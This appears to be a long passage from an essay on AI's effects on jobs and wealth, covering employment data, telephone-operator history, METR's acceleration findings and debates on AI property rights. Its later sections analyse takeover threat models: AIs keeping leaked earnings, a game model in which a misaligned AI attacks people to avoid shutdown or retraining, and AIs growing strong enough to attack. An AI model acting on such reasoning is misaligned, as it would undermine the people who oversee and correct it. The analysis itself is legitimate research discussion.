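Restrepo's result about wages also concerns workers as a group, and some would lose. While a skill includes at least one essential task that machines cannot do, people with that skill are scarce and may earn a great deal. Once machines can do the last such task, those people's pay drops to the cost of the compute that could replace them. The paper's title comes from its closing thought that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world of such machines "we would not be missed".

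### Jobs in 2026

So far, AI has not reduced total employment in the United States. In September 2026 the economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, that the share of prime-age Americans with jobs was still close to its record high. Software developers made up a growing share of workers, although AI now writes much of their code. There were about as many translators as in 2022. Smith also cites an estimate from The Economist that AI has created about a million American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 lay-offs that employers have attributed to it since mid-2023.

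Some of those new jobs may not last. About 320,000 of them are in industries that build and equip data centres, and electricians who finish wiring one data centre will need another project. Smith also cites research showing that companies that adopt more AI tend to hire more people, including beginners. This is encouraging, but successful companies may adopt AI sooner, and they may be growing by taking customers from rivals that are shrinking.

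Radiology is often cited as a job that AI was expected to eliminate but did not. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet there is a shortage of radiologists. Reading scans is only one part of the job. Radiologists also compare the scan with the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, explain it to others and sign the report. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu describe most jobs as bundles of tasks "that must be performed together".

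Agents may be able to take over whole jobs. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, give the example of a bookkeeping agent that closes a company's monthly accounts. If one person could catch the mistakes of 50 such agents, the employer would have little reason to keep the other bookkeepers for the leftover tasks. Gupta and Kumar forecast that 93% of the 236 occupations they studied will face at least a moderate risk in the San Francisco area by 2030. But the forecast depends on their assumptions about what agents can do and how quickly companies will adopt them, and Epoch AI's tests suggest agents are still too unreliable to take over most jobs completely.

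*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers.

Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left their employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, not to assist with them. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

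Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against the most common alternative explanation, that higher rates caused it. According to the Stanford institute SIEPR, other researchers have also found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

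Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also know things they learned through practice. Jason Furman, a former head of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, compares his junior and senior jobs there in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026). As a junior staff member in the 1990s, he wrote memos, tracked data and drafted reports, and he thinks AI could now do 95% of that job. The other 5% was looking after his boss on trips. As head of the council, he spent most of his time briefing the president, testifying to Congress and persuading people, and he does not think AI could do that job.

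Furman believes about ten people with AI could now do most of what his staff of 35 did. But he says he would not be the person he is without that first job. If employers stop hiring beginners, the experienced workers who look safe today may have few successors, and companies might then turn to AI for senior work because they had no one else.

### Why steady employment does not settle the question

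People who expect AI to remain a partial substitute predict that most workers will keep their jobs in 2026. So do most people who expect it to become a general substitute later, because it is not one yet. Continued employment in 2026 is therefore not evidence for either view. It counts only against people who said that mass unemployment would already be here.

Horses again show how a good record can mislead. By 1910 their numbers in the United States had been growing for decades, even as canals, railways and the telegraph spread, because these technologies still left work for horses. A forecast of continued growth based on those accurate figures would have been wrong within about ten years.

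Workers' prospects may even look best shortly before machines replace them. In the task model, automation makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. In Restrepo's model, the people who can do the last essential tasks are scarce and well paid until machines can do those tasks too. We would therefore expect high wages for electricians and a shortage of radiologists whether human work had a long future or was becoming a bottleneck that companies were eager to remove.

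Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that any lasting effects would probably take years to appear in employment data, and that even strong findings about the present deserve scepticism. This caution applies equally to the gap among young workers and to the healthy employment totals.

Leontief and Hinton made predictions that failed, and so did Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but we can't infer from them what would happen to wages if such machines did arrive, because no such machines have existed.

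Better evidence would come from tracking whether people or AI end up doing new tasks. Smith reports a US Census Bureau survey of companies that use AI, in which 10% said that AI had performed a task an employee used to do and 11% said that it had introduced a task nobody had been doing. Smith takes this as a sign that new work is keeping up with the old work that AI takes over. But the survey figures don't show whether a person or the AI does the new task. In the task model, the labour share recovers to 0.6 if people do the new tasks and stays at 0.5 if AI does them.

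## How much speed matters

Even if people end up doing the new tasks, those tasks have to appear before displaced workers run out of money. Slow change has softened past displacements because it let many workers finish their careers while their children chose other trades, and gave those who lost out time to organise, vote and win some protection.

### Retirement or dismissal

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, 3% of them leave each year, and nobody joins. After *n* years, 100,000 × 0.97ⁿ workers remain, so the occupation halves in about 23 years without any employer having to dismiss anyone.

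Now suppose demand for the work halves in five years, falling by about 13% a year. In the first year employers need 13,000 fewer workers, but only 3,000 leave on their own, so about 10,000 lose their jobs. Over the five years, about 12,000 leave and 38,000 lose their jobs.

Slow displacement works only if young people see it coming and stay out of the occupation. They don't always; the number of hand-loom weavers kept rising while their pay collapsed. Slow displacement also shifts some of the harm to people who never had the job. Lay-off counts leave out graduates who can't get hired as junior programmers, for example.

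### Time for politics

British workers gained the vote in stages between 1867 and 1918, and the government introduced old-age pensions in 1908 and unemployment insurance in 1911. These reforms came far too late for the hand-loom weavers but helped their great-grandchildren. In a country that elects its government every four years, voters get five or six chances to respond to a change that takes 23 years, but only one or two if it takes five years.

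On the other hand, slow losses are easy to ignore because they affect few people in any one year, while a sudden shock can make governments act quickly. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the economy, the British government took days to promise to pay most of the wages of workers sent home by their employers. But it expected them to return to work within months. Promising to support people whom no employer expects to rehire is a much bigger commitment, and it is unclear whether governments would make it as readily.

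### The telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a board. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer, and operators made up about half of its workforce. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), a study of what happened when machines took over the work, estimates that about one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

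Automatic telephone exchanges let callers connect themselves by dialling. Inventors had a working system in the 1890s, but AT&T did not start recommending it to its local companies until 1917, when the network was becoming too large for manual exchanges to handle well. Each new subscriber added a possible connection to every existing subscriber, so operators in big cities had more and more to learn. An exchange needed two or three years of preparation before it could switch to dialling, though the switch itself took a few minutes.

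Cities switched from manual exchanges at different dates, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with local conditions. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore track cities before and after the change and compare them with similar cities that had not yet switched. They concentrated on about 2,800 cities with no more than 100,000 people, which usually switched all at once.

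They also followed individual operators from one census to the next, which is hard because most women changed their surnames when they married. They used family trees posted on a genealogy website to trace 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They compared these women with operators in cities that had not switched, and with other working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhoods.

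After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Ten years later, the women who had been operators were less likely to be working than comparable women, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry, but others, especially the older ones, left the workforce.

This is a little surprising, because as many as 40% of operators left each year anyway. At that rate, an occupation that stops hiring halves in about 16 months without any dismissals, which is less time than AT&T needed to prepare an exchange. But high turnover did little for the women who wanted to stay. Some women left after a year to marry or move on, while others had made a career of the job at a time when women had few careers open to them.

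The young women who would have followed them did much better, and their employment rate did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or worked in restaurants, often for less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that local wages dropped, although wage records for the period are limited. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

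The change was sudden in each city but slow across the country. Only 32% of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last exchange switched in 1978. The telephone industry employed more operators in 1930 (182,000) than in 1920 (135,000) because the network grew faster than the machines spread. The national total did not show what had happened in Lawrence. An operator who lost her job there could, in principle, have done the same work in Lowell for another 14 years.

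Slow national change gave the operators little political protection. Cities where operators had formed unions by 1920 were, if anything, more likely to switch by 1940, and company unions replaced the independent ones in the early 1920s.

Feigenbaum and Gross point out that dialling affected a much smaller share of all jobs than AI might. It also automated only the work of connecting calls, so the next generation could still find other jobs, such as typing letters or serving food.

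### How fast AI is improving

AI's effect on workers depends on how quickly it improves, how quickly people adopt it and how quickly they reorganise their work around it. These speeds can differ widely.

The best evidence that capabilities are improving faster comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

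According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

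The figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR also says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

METR tentatively estimates that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, by helping the people who build it. Electric motors may have helped to make better electric motors, but never at close to this rate. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. If models would have needed ten years at the old pace to learn a bookkeeper's job, they need five at twice the pace, and fewer bookkeepers will have retired by then.

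The acceleration may not extend to every kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier speed-up, which seems to have begun with the reasoning models of 2024, but noted that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are hard to check.

METR also measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests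 useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How fast people are adopting it

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early autumn 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) reports recent averages from the same survey of 40.7% for businesses with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones, which rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later.

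Other surveys give higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms used AI. But use was often light. More than two-thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

So far, few businesses think AI has changed how many people they employ. Nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the Census Bureau's survey in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses said that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

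The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years. If 3% of staff leave each year, about 9% will have left by then, which is far more than 0.7%, so firms could make that cut without dismissing anyone. But a small average cut could be a large one for a particular occupation, as it was for telephone operators. The executives also answered before most of the models released in 2026 existed.

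Counting users may also miss much of the growth, because a firm that asks a chatbot one question counts the same as one that runs agents all night. In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Narayanan contrasts an earlier estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI with another estimate that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Spending is rising much faster than the number of users. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year. Some of that money comes from consumers, but the growth suggests that existing users are relying on AI much more heavily.

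### The electric motor and the factory

Buying a new technology is often quicker than learning to use it well. Power stations began selling electricity in American cities in the early 1880s. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and their share did not reach half until about 1920. The large gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1990, when people were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity.

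A steam-powered factory usually had one big engine, which turned long overhead shafts. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, so owners packed the machines close to the shafts, often on several floors. Many owners first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with a large motor and changing nothing else, which didn't save them much. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then spread the machines over a single floor in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But the new layout often required a new building, and few owners wanted to abandon an old one that still made money.

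Narayanan expects AI to meet similar delays. One objection is that an AI agent, unlike a motor, might redesign the workplace where it is used. It could study how a company handles invoices, propose a better method, write the software and train the remaining staff. Much reorganisation now consists of changing software, and the rewrite of Bun showed how quickly agents can do that.

The reply is partly right. AT&T's two or three years of preparation included drawing up new telephone numbers and directories, which an agent could now do in an afternoon. But AT&T also had to get approval from regulators, install heavy equipment and deliver a new telephone to every subscriber, and an agent could not have sped those up much. Reorganising a company also depends on the kind of judgement that agents lacked in METR's tests. No automatic check can show whether merging two departments is a good idea, and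 it may take years to find out.

Agents could shorten the delay in another way, though. A new company could use them from the start and never hire the staff that an older rival would have to retrain or dismiss. If such companies won, work would shift to them as their rivals went bankrupt, which can happen too quickly for staff numbers to fall gradually through retirement.

### Whether speed alone breaks the comparison

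If AT&T had automated every exchange in the country on one night in 1924, well over 100,000 women would have lost their jobs at once, with no Lowell to move to, and other employers might have taken years to absorb them. This would have been much crueller than what happened, but the same kind of loss. Girls leaving school could still have learned to type, and AT&T's shareholders would still have collected the savings.

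Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, treats speed as one of five tests of whether AI breaks with earlier technological revolutions. The old pattern holds if labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, but a break becomes more likely if AI overwhelms them within months. The pandemic shows why speed alone can't settle the question. American unemployment rose from below 4% to above 14% in two months in 2020, overwhelming the labour market, but most of the jobs came back because employers still needed people to do them. Another of Makrehchi's tests, whether AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, comes closer to what would make AI different.

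Slower displacements in the past did not always hurt less, either. Many samurai had far less time to adjust than the weavers but fared better, because the new government still needed them.

Rapid automation can, for a while, affect workers as if AI could do every job. If AI shrinks 20 occupations at once, bookkeepers can't become claims clerks, because the claims clerks are looking for work too. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation was already outpacing the creation of new tasks before AI agents arrived, and faster automation would widen the gap unless new tasks also appeared faster. Recovery was weaker in cities that lost their telephone operators during the Depression, which also suggests that displacement is harder to recover from when other work is scarce. But if people are still better than machines at something, new work can eventually catch up, though perhaps too late for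 many of those who lost their jobs.

Speed could do the most lasting damage in politics, provided that AI is also general. Workers who expect to lose the power to strike can use it beforehand to win pensions, shares in companies or legal rights. They might manage this over 40 years, but if they had only five, many would still be arguing about whether the threat was real when their employers stopped needing them. Autonomy would leave them even less time, because workers who are needed to direct AI can still strike.

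A general substitute would still do harm if it spread slowly. Suppose employers used machines to replace only workers who chose to leave, and replaced 3% of their remaining staff this way each year. Employment would halve in 23 years and fall to a tenth of its original level in about 76. Young people who would once have become operators became typists instead, but in this case machines would do the typing too.

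## Whether owning AI keeps humans in power

Workers replaced by a general substitute would need income other than wages. Unlike horses, people own property, and AI could make some of it far more valuable, so many who expect machines to take most jobs hope that humanity will live off its investments. But most households own too little for that, and Carvalho fears that the gains will go to a small elite. At best, then, ownership could protect some people, and even they would lose that protection if AI gradually acquired their wealth or seized it.

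### Why owners might fall behind

Beren Millidge's May 2024 essay compares future humans to the landed aristocracy. Millidge assumes that people own everything at the outset, AI spreads slowly and nobody uses force. Even under these very favorable conditions, Millidge expects people's share of wealth to shrink, for five reasons.

The most valuable kind of property changes over time. Before industrialisation it was land. Factories and railways then earned higher returns and could expand much further, so industrialists who had started with little overtook the landowners. AI may likewise create assets that hardly exist today, and a family that owns shops and flats would not automatically own any of them.

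Millidge doubts that anyone can buy a small piece of everything as a precaution. An ordinary index fund holds shares in large, established companies, while much of the growth in a technological upheaval comes from new companies. Outsiders often can't buy into them early, and the most successful may need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares.

Owners also tend to charge less than their property is worth to the person using it, which Millidge calls value leakage. Feudal landlords could take nearly everything a tenant produced beyond what he needed to live on, because they knew what a field would yield and the tenant had nowhere else to go. A landlord who rented a field to a mill owner had little idea what a mill could earn, so he charged roughly the going rate and the mill owner kept the rest. Suppose someone rents computers to an AI for £100 a day, and the AI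 earns £130 with them. If the AI can keep the £30, it has begun to build up its own capital.

Growth makes this worse, in Millidge's view, because newcomers reinvest whatever they gain and most of the wealth in a fast-growing economy is new.

Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do. Somebody with a tiny stake in 3,000 companies can't watch any of them closely. Shareholders can prevent the worst abuses, but they leave most decisions to the managers. AI managers would be faster and harder to follow than human ones, so people could lose practical control of companies long before they lost their shares.

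### How fast the human share would shrink

Millidge argues that if owners lose even 1% to newcomers in each round of growth, their share will shrink geometrically, and calls it "essentially mathematically impossible" to keep control of a changing economy without capturing all the value. This conclusion depends on whether the 1% comes out of everything the owners hold or only out of the new growth.

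Leakage to AIs comes out of what people's property earns. Suppose people own all the property, worth 100, the economy grows by 10% a round, and AIs obtain 1% of the return. People earn 10 and lose 0.1, so they end the round with 109.9 out of 110. In general, if growth is *g* and a fraction *l* of the return leaks, each round multiplies people's share by 1 − *lg*/(1 + *g*). The share would fall much faster if AIs gained 1% of everything people own each round, because it would be multiplied by 0.99 each time and halve in about 69 rounds.

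| What AIs gain each round | Growth per round | Rounds until people's share halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of everything people own | Any rate | About 69 |
| 1% of the return on what people own | 10% | About 760 |
| Half of the return on what people own | 30% | Fewer than 6 |

If a round is a year, one case takes six years and the other takes 760. The conclusion that owners will lose their dominance therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the leak and the rate of growth, and nobody knows either for an economy run by AI.

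Millidge guesses that established owners capture less than half of the value created today, and that they did no better in the Industrial Revolution. Until now, the rest has gone to other people. If it all went to AIs instead, we would be near the bottom of the table, but an AI takes wealth away from humanity only if it can keep the money.

The table also assumes that people reinvest all their remaining income. Suppose nothing more leaks, but AIs already own 1% of all wealth and both AIs and people earn a 10% return. If AIs reinvest all of their return while people spend two-fifths of theirs, AIs would still own half of all wealth after about 124 rounds.

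A tax on the AIs' returns could keep people's share from falling towards zero. If a government took 20% of those returns and gave it to people, people's share would settle at about 95% with 1% of their own returns leaking, and at about 29% with half leaking. "Mathematically impossible" is therefore too strong, at least while people can still collect the tax. Millidge expects people's political power to last longer than their economic power, and thinks welfare states could pass on much of the new wealth. Duvenaud's comparison with oil states suggests that governments might lose interest in doing so.

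People can get richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. In the fastest case in the table, their wealth more than doubles in the time it takes their share to halve. Millidge thinks almost everyone might live far better than today while their share approaches zero, and points out that the descendants of aristocrats have modern medicine and easy travel. But people could still become poorer if AI bid up the price of something they need, such as land.

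### If AI serves its owners

The main reply to Millidge came from a commenter, who argued that if developers can make AI reliably loyal, and loyal AI performs as well as any other kind, people should keep most of their capital even if some AIs are disloyal. The commenter compared this to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats held a given share of the capital and the same share of industrialists and workers devoted themselves to enriching them, in which case the aristocrats would easily have stayed in power.

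If AIs were loyal to the owners, most of Millidge's reasons would no longer apply. The AI that earned £130 from rented computers would hand over the extra £30. Other AIs could find the new kinds of asset, work out what a tenant could afford to pay, and read the accounts of all 3,000 companies. The managers would still know more than the owners, but they would use what they knew on the owners' behalf.

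But the conditions are hard to meet. If making an AI loyal also made it slightly less productive, disloyal AIs would grow richer a little faster, and the gap would compound. The AI must also be loyal to the right people. A company's AI might serve the company perfectly and still do nothing for someone whose pension fund holds the company's shares. The reader also assumed that nobody would resort to violence.

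Millidge partly agrees with the reply, and writes that there is little economic reason to build AIs that work for themselves. Such AIs are more likely to come from mistakes, hostile people, or companies giving their systems a little more autonomy each year. Millidge would therefore allow agents that carry out limited tasks but leave the pursuit of long-term goals to humans. Another reader doubted that companies would respect this limit, since an employee who can work towards a distant goal is usually worth more than one who can't. That seems right, as Mollick found Claude Fable 5.2 useful partly because it scheduled its own future tasks.

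The reply succeeds against leakage, but it moves the problem to alignment. OpenAI, after all, owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Whether AIs would respect human property

If some AIs did end up working for themselves, people would need another way to protect what they owned. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes letting such AIs own property too. He argues that an AI with savings would hesitate to rob people, because it might be the next victim. He adds that robbery would leave the AI with less to buy, since few people or AIs would work or invest if somebody might seize the results.

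Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states have the votes to amend the Constitution and the soldiers to enforce the change, yet they don't divide Alaska up among themselves. Assadi attributes this partly to fellow feeling, but more to the damage that seizing Alaska would do to everyone's trust in property.

Guive Assadi cites Russia as a real case of mass confiscation. The Bolsheviks took over industry and requisitioned crops there between 1918 and 1921. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he told the podcast host Daniel Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg fell by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't account for all of these declines.

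The argument gives AIs a reason to leave human owners alone even if those owners do nothing useful. But AIs might get the same security by respecting only one another's property. Filan suggested that they could agree to rob only those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that today's best AI will one day be obsolete and will want to keep what it has earned, so a rule that the useless lose everything would threaten AIs too. Even AIs that expected to stay useful might need the labour of weaker ones, which could refuse to work if they expected to be robbed later.

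Filan also pointed out that people kill pigs without worrying that AI will learn from the example. Assadi answered that pigs can't understand an offer to trade, and that most people have never thought about what might replace people, whereas AIs will know from the start that better AIs are coming. He compared AI to Amazon, which is far more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on the beach but does not take his stock. However, Amazon also answers to courts and police that people control.

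History better supports the idea that property rights can stay secure for one group while others are denied them. American slaveholders had secure property while the people they enslaved could legally own almost nothing. British settlers took Aboriginal land for more than a century without making investors in London fear for their own property. Japan's government stopped paying the samurai and went on to industrialise. In each case, the people who kept their rights could see that they were not in the group losing theirs.

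Assadi accepts that total expropriation sometimes benefits those who carry it out, and cites the British conquest of Tasmania as the clearest case. He thinks the danger is greatest when a powerful society suddenly meets a much weaker one with which it shares no law, whereas AIs that developed within human companies and courts would depend on them. That dependence would probably help, but enslaved Americans lived under American law for generations, and that law denied them property. People would be safer if AIs and humans were so mixed in companies and alliances that nobody could easily separate them. He argues that refusing AIs any rights has the opposite effect, because it gives them all the same grievance.

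A single AI strong enough to defeat everyone would face no threat from others and would not need the system. Assadi puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself without needing more chips, at only 5% to 10%. METR's later finding that AI is already speeding up its own development makes that estimate look low, though this speedup is happening with a growing supply of chips. Assadi also doubts that separate AIs could coordinate perfectly, since they could hide information from one another and break their promises. Coordination might be much easier, however, for a million copies of one model than for 49 states.

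Paying AIs, as the proposal requires, would deliberately reduce people's share of the economy. By Millidge's arithmetic, if AIs kept a tenth of the returns in an economy growing by 30% a round, people's share would halve in about 30 rounds. Assadi expects developers to train AIs that willingly hand over most of their pay, or to keep part-ownership of each AI. He conceded to Filan that the scheme would be pointless if developers could guarantee such loyalty forever. It is a kind of insurance for a time when AIs' values have drifted.

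### Trading instead of fighting

In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also argue that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, but they rely on trade. They describe the present relationship between people and a capable, misaligned AI as a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. People would attack by, for example, switching the AI off or retraining it, and the AI would attack by permanently disabling people.

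| | AIs attack | AIs hold back |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People get 5,000, AIs get 0 |
| People hold back | People get 0, AIs get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs attack, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AIs hold back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each get 1,000.

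Salib and Goldstein argue that punishment can't solve this, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has little more to lose. A treaty between people and AIs wouldn't work either, since the side that broke it might leave no courts to enforce it. But a court could enforce small contracts, such as one in which people give an AI some computing time in return for a vaccine. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have won by attacking.

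They add that players who care less about the future will need more trades, but this is true only up to a point. If each trade is worth 0.1% less to an AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, less than it would gain by attacking. These numbers are only illustrative, and AIs might trade so often that each deal is worth almost as much as the one before. But an AI would still have to expect trade to remain profitable for a very long time.

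Conflict can also be a stable outcome, even when both sides gain a lot from trade, because a side that expects an attack does best by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs legal rights would help by showing them that people intend to cooperate.

Their argument works only if people have something to sell, and they admit that it fails in the long run if human labour loses its value to AIs. Whether it does depends largely on what AIs are short of. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and does everything better than people. If it is short of chips, it gains by paying people to look after its servers, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for what it needs most, and it would rather take the power stations.

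Avoiding war would not necessarily leave people with much. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. War is worth 40% to each side, so both would accept any peaceful division that gave them more. But if the AIs had a 99% chance of winning, war would be worth about 79% to them and less than 1% to people. A peaceful bargain could then leave people with anywhere from about 1% to about 21%. In this kind of bargaining, people's share depends on how well they could fight, whatever they owned at the start.

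### Whether rights would speed up the loss

Some readers have worried that these rights would help AIs take over. In *ai rights for human safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, one reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author of the paper replied that this depends largely on whether people keep an advantage in producing something, and pointed to manufacturing's shrinking share of the economy, much as Albrecht does. AI that could substitute for human labor in general would weaken that hope too.

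Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI could use its earnings to become stronger and attack once it no longer feared losing. They would therefore deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, and would let them keep property only if they didn't use it to become more dangerous. They still argue that rights would usually reduce the risk, but this depends on their model's assumption that an AI strong enough to threaten people would attack if it had no rights. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that companies can learn to control such systems by other means, letting AIs own property would add a new risk and do little to reduce the existing one.

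Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, go further and argue that giving AI almost any rights, including those of a company run only by machines, is a slippery slope towards human disempowerment. They want people to keep control of AI systems and courts to be able to read the systems' decisions.

People harmed by AIs might also be unable to collect compensation. Claudio Zucca points out, in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. An owner could therefore split one business into a thousand entities with very little money in each, leaving anyone who sued with nothing to collect. If all the entities ran on the same model, one fault could also make them all do harm at once.

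### What AI can own today

An AI system in the United States currently cannot legally own anything. The law treats it as somebody's property, so its owner could take any money it earned.

Several US states have passed laws to prevent AI from being recognized as a legal person. Idaho passed one in 2022 that also covered animals and the natural environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed a similar law that month. Oklahoma's House had passed a similar bill in March by 94 votes to 2, and a Kentucky legislator proposed another in September, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

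AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that laws banning AI personhood change little for now, because AIs never had the rights of legal persons. The laws mainly stop judges from granting any. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin were more specific and included bans on AIs owning property and holding corporate office. The article calls such bans premature because legal status might one day give an AI a reason to obey the law, but it also expresses doubt that today's language models should have that status.

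The bans close the most direct route by which wealth could pass to AIs. If Assadi or Salib and Goldstein are right, the bans also leave a capable AI with less to lose by rebelling. That concern is not yet pressing, because present systems have shown little sign of lasting goals of their own. It is also easier to grant rights later than to take them back from an AI that has grown rich.

However, the bans leave room for AI-run companies, because a company is already a legal person. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, is considering a new kind called an Artificial Intelligence Company. It would give an AI agent a legal entity that could sign contracts, own property and be sued, under official supervision (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). The company would need only one human (Cawley, 2026, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*). In October the chairman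 of the House Oversight Committee, James Comer, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, 2026, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*). The plan was still a proposal on 19 November (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

Hoel and Aguirre compare the proposed entity to a limited company with a single member. In an ordinary single-member company, the member owns the business and can take the profits. If the same applied in Delaware, the AI would manage the property without owning it. The human would be in the position Millidge describes, legally entitled to the money but knowing far less than the manager about where it comes from.
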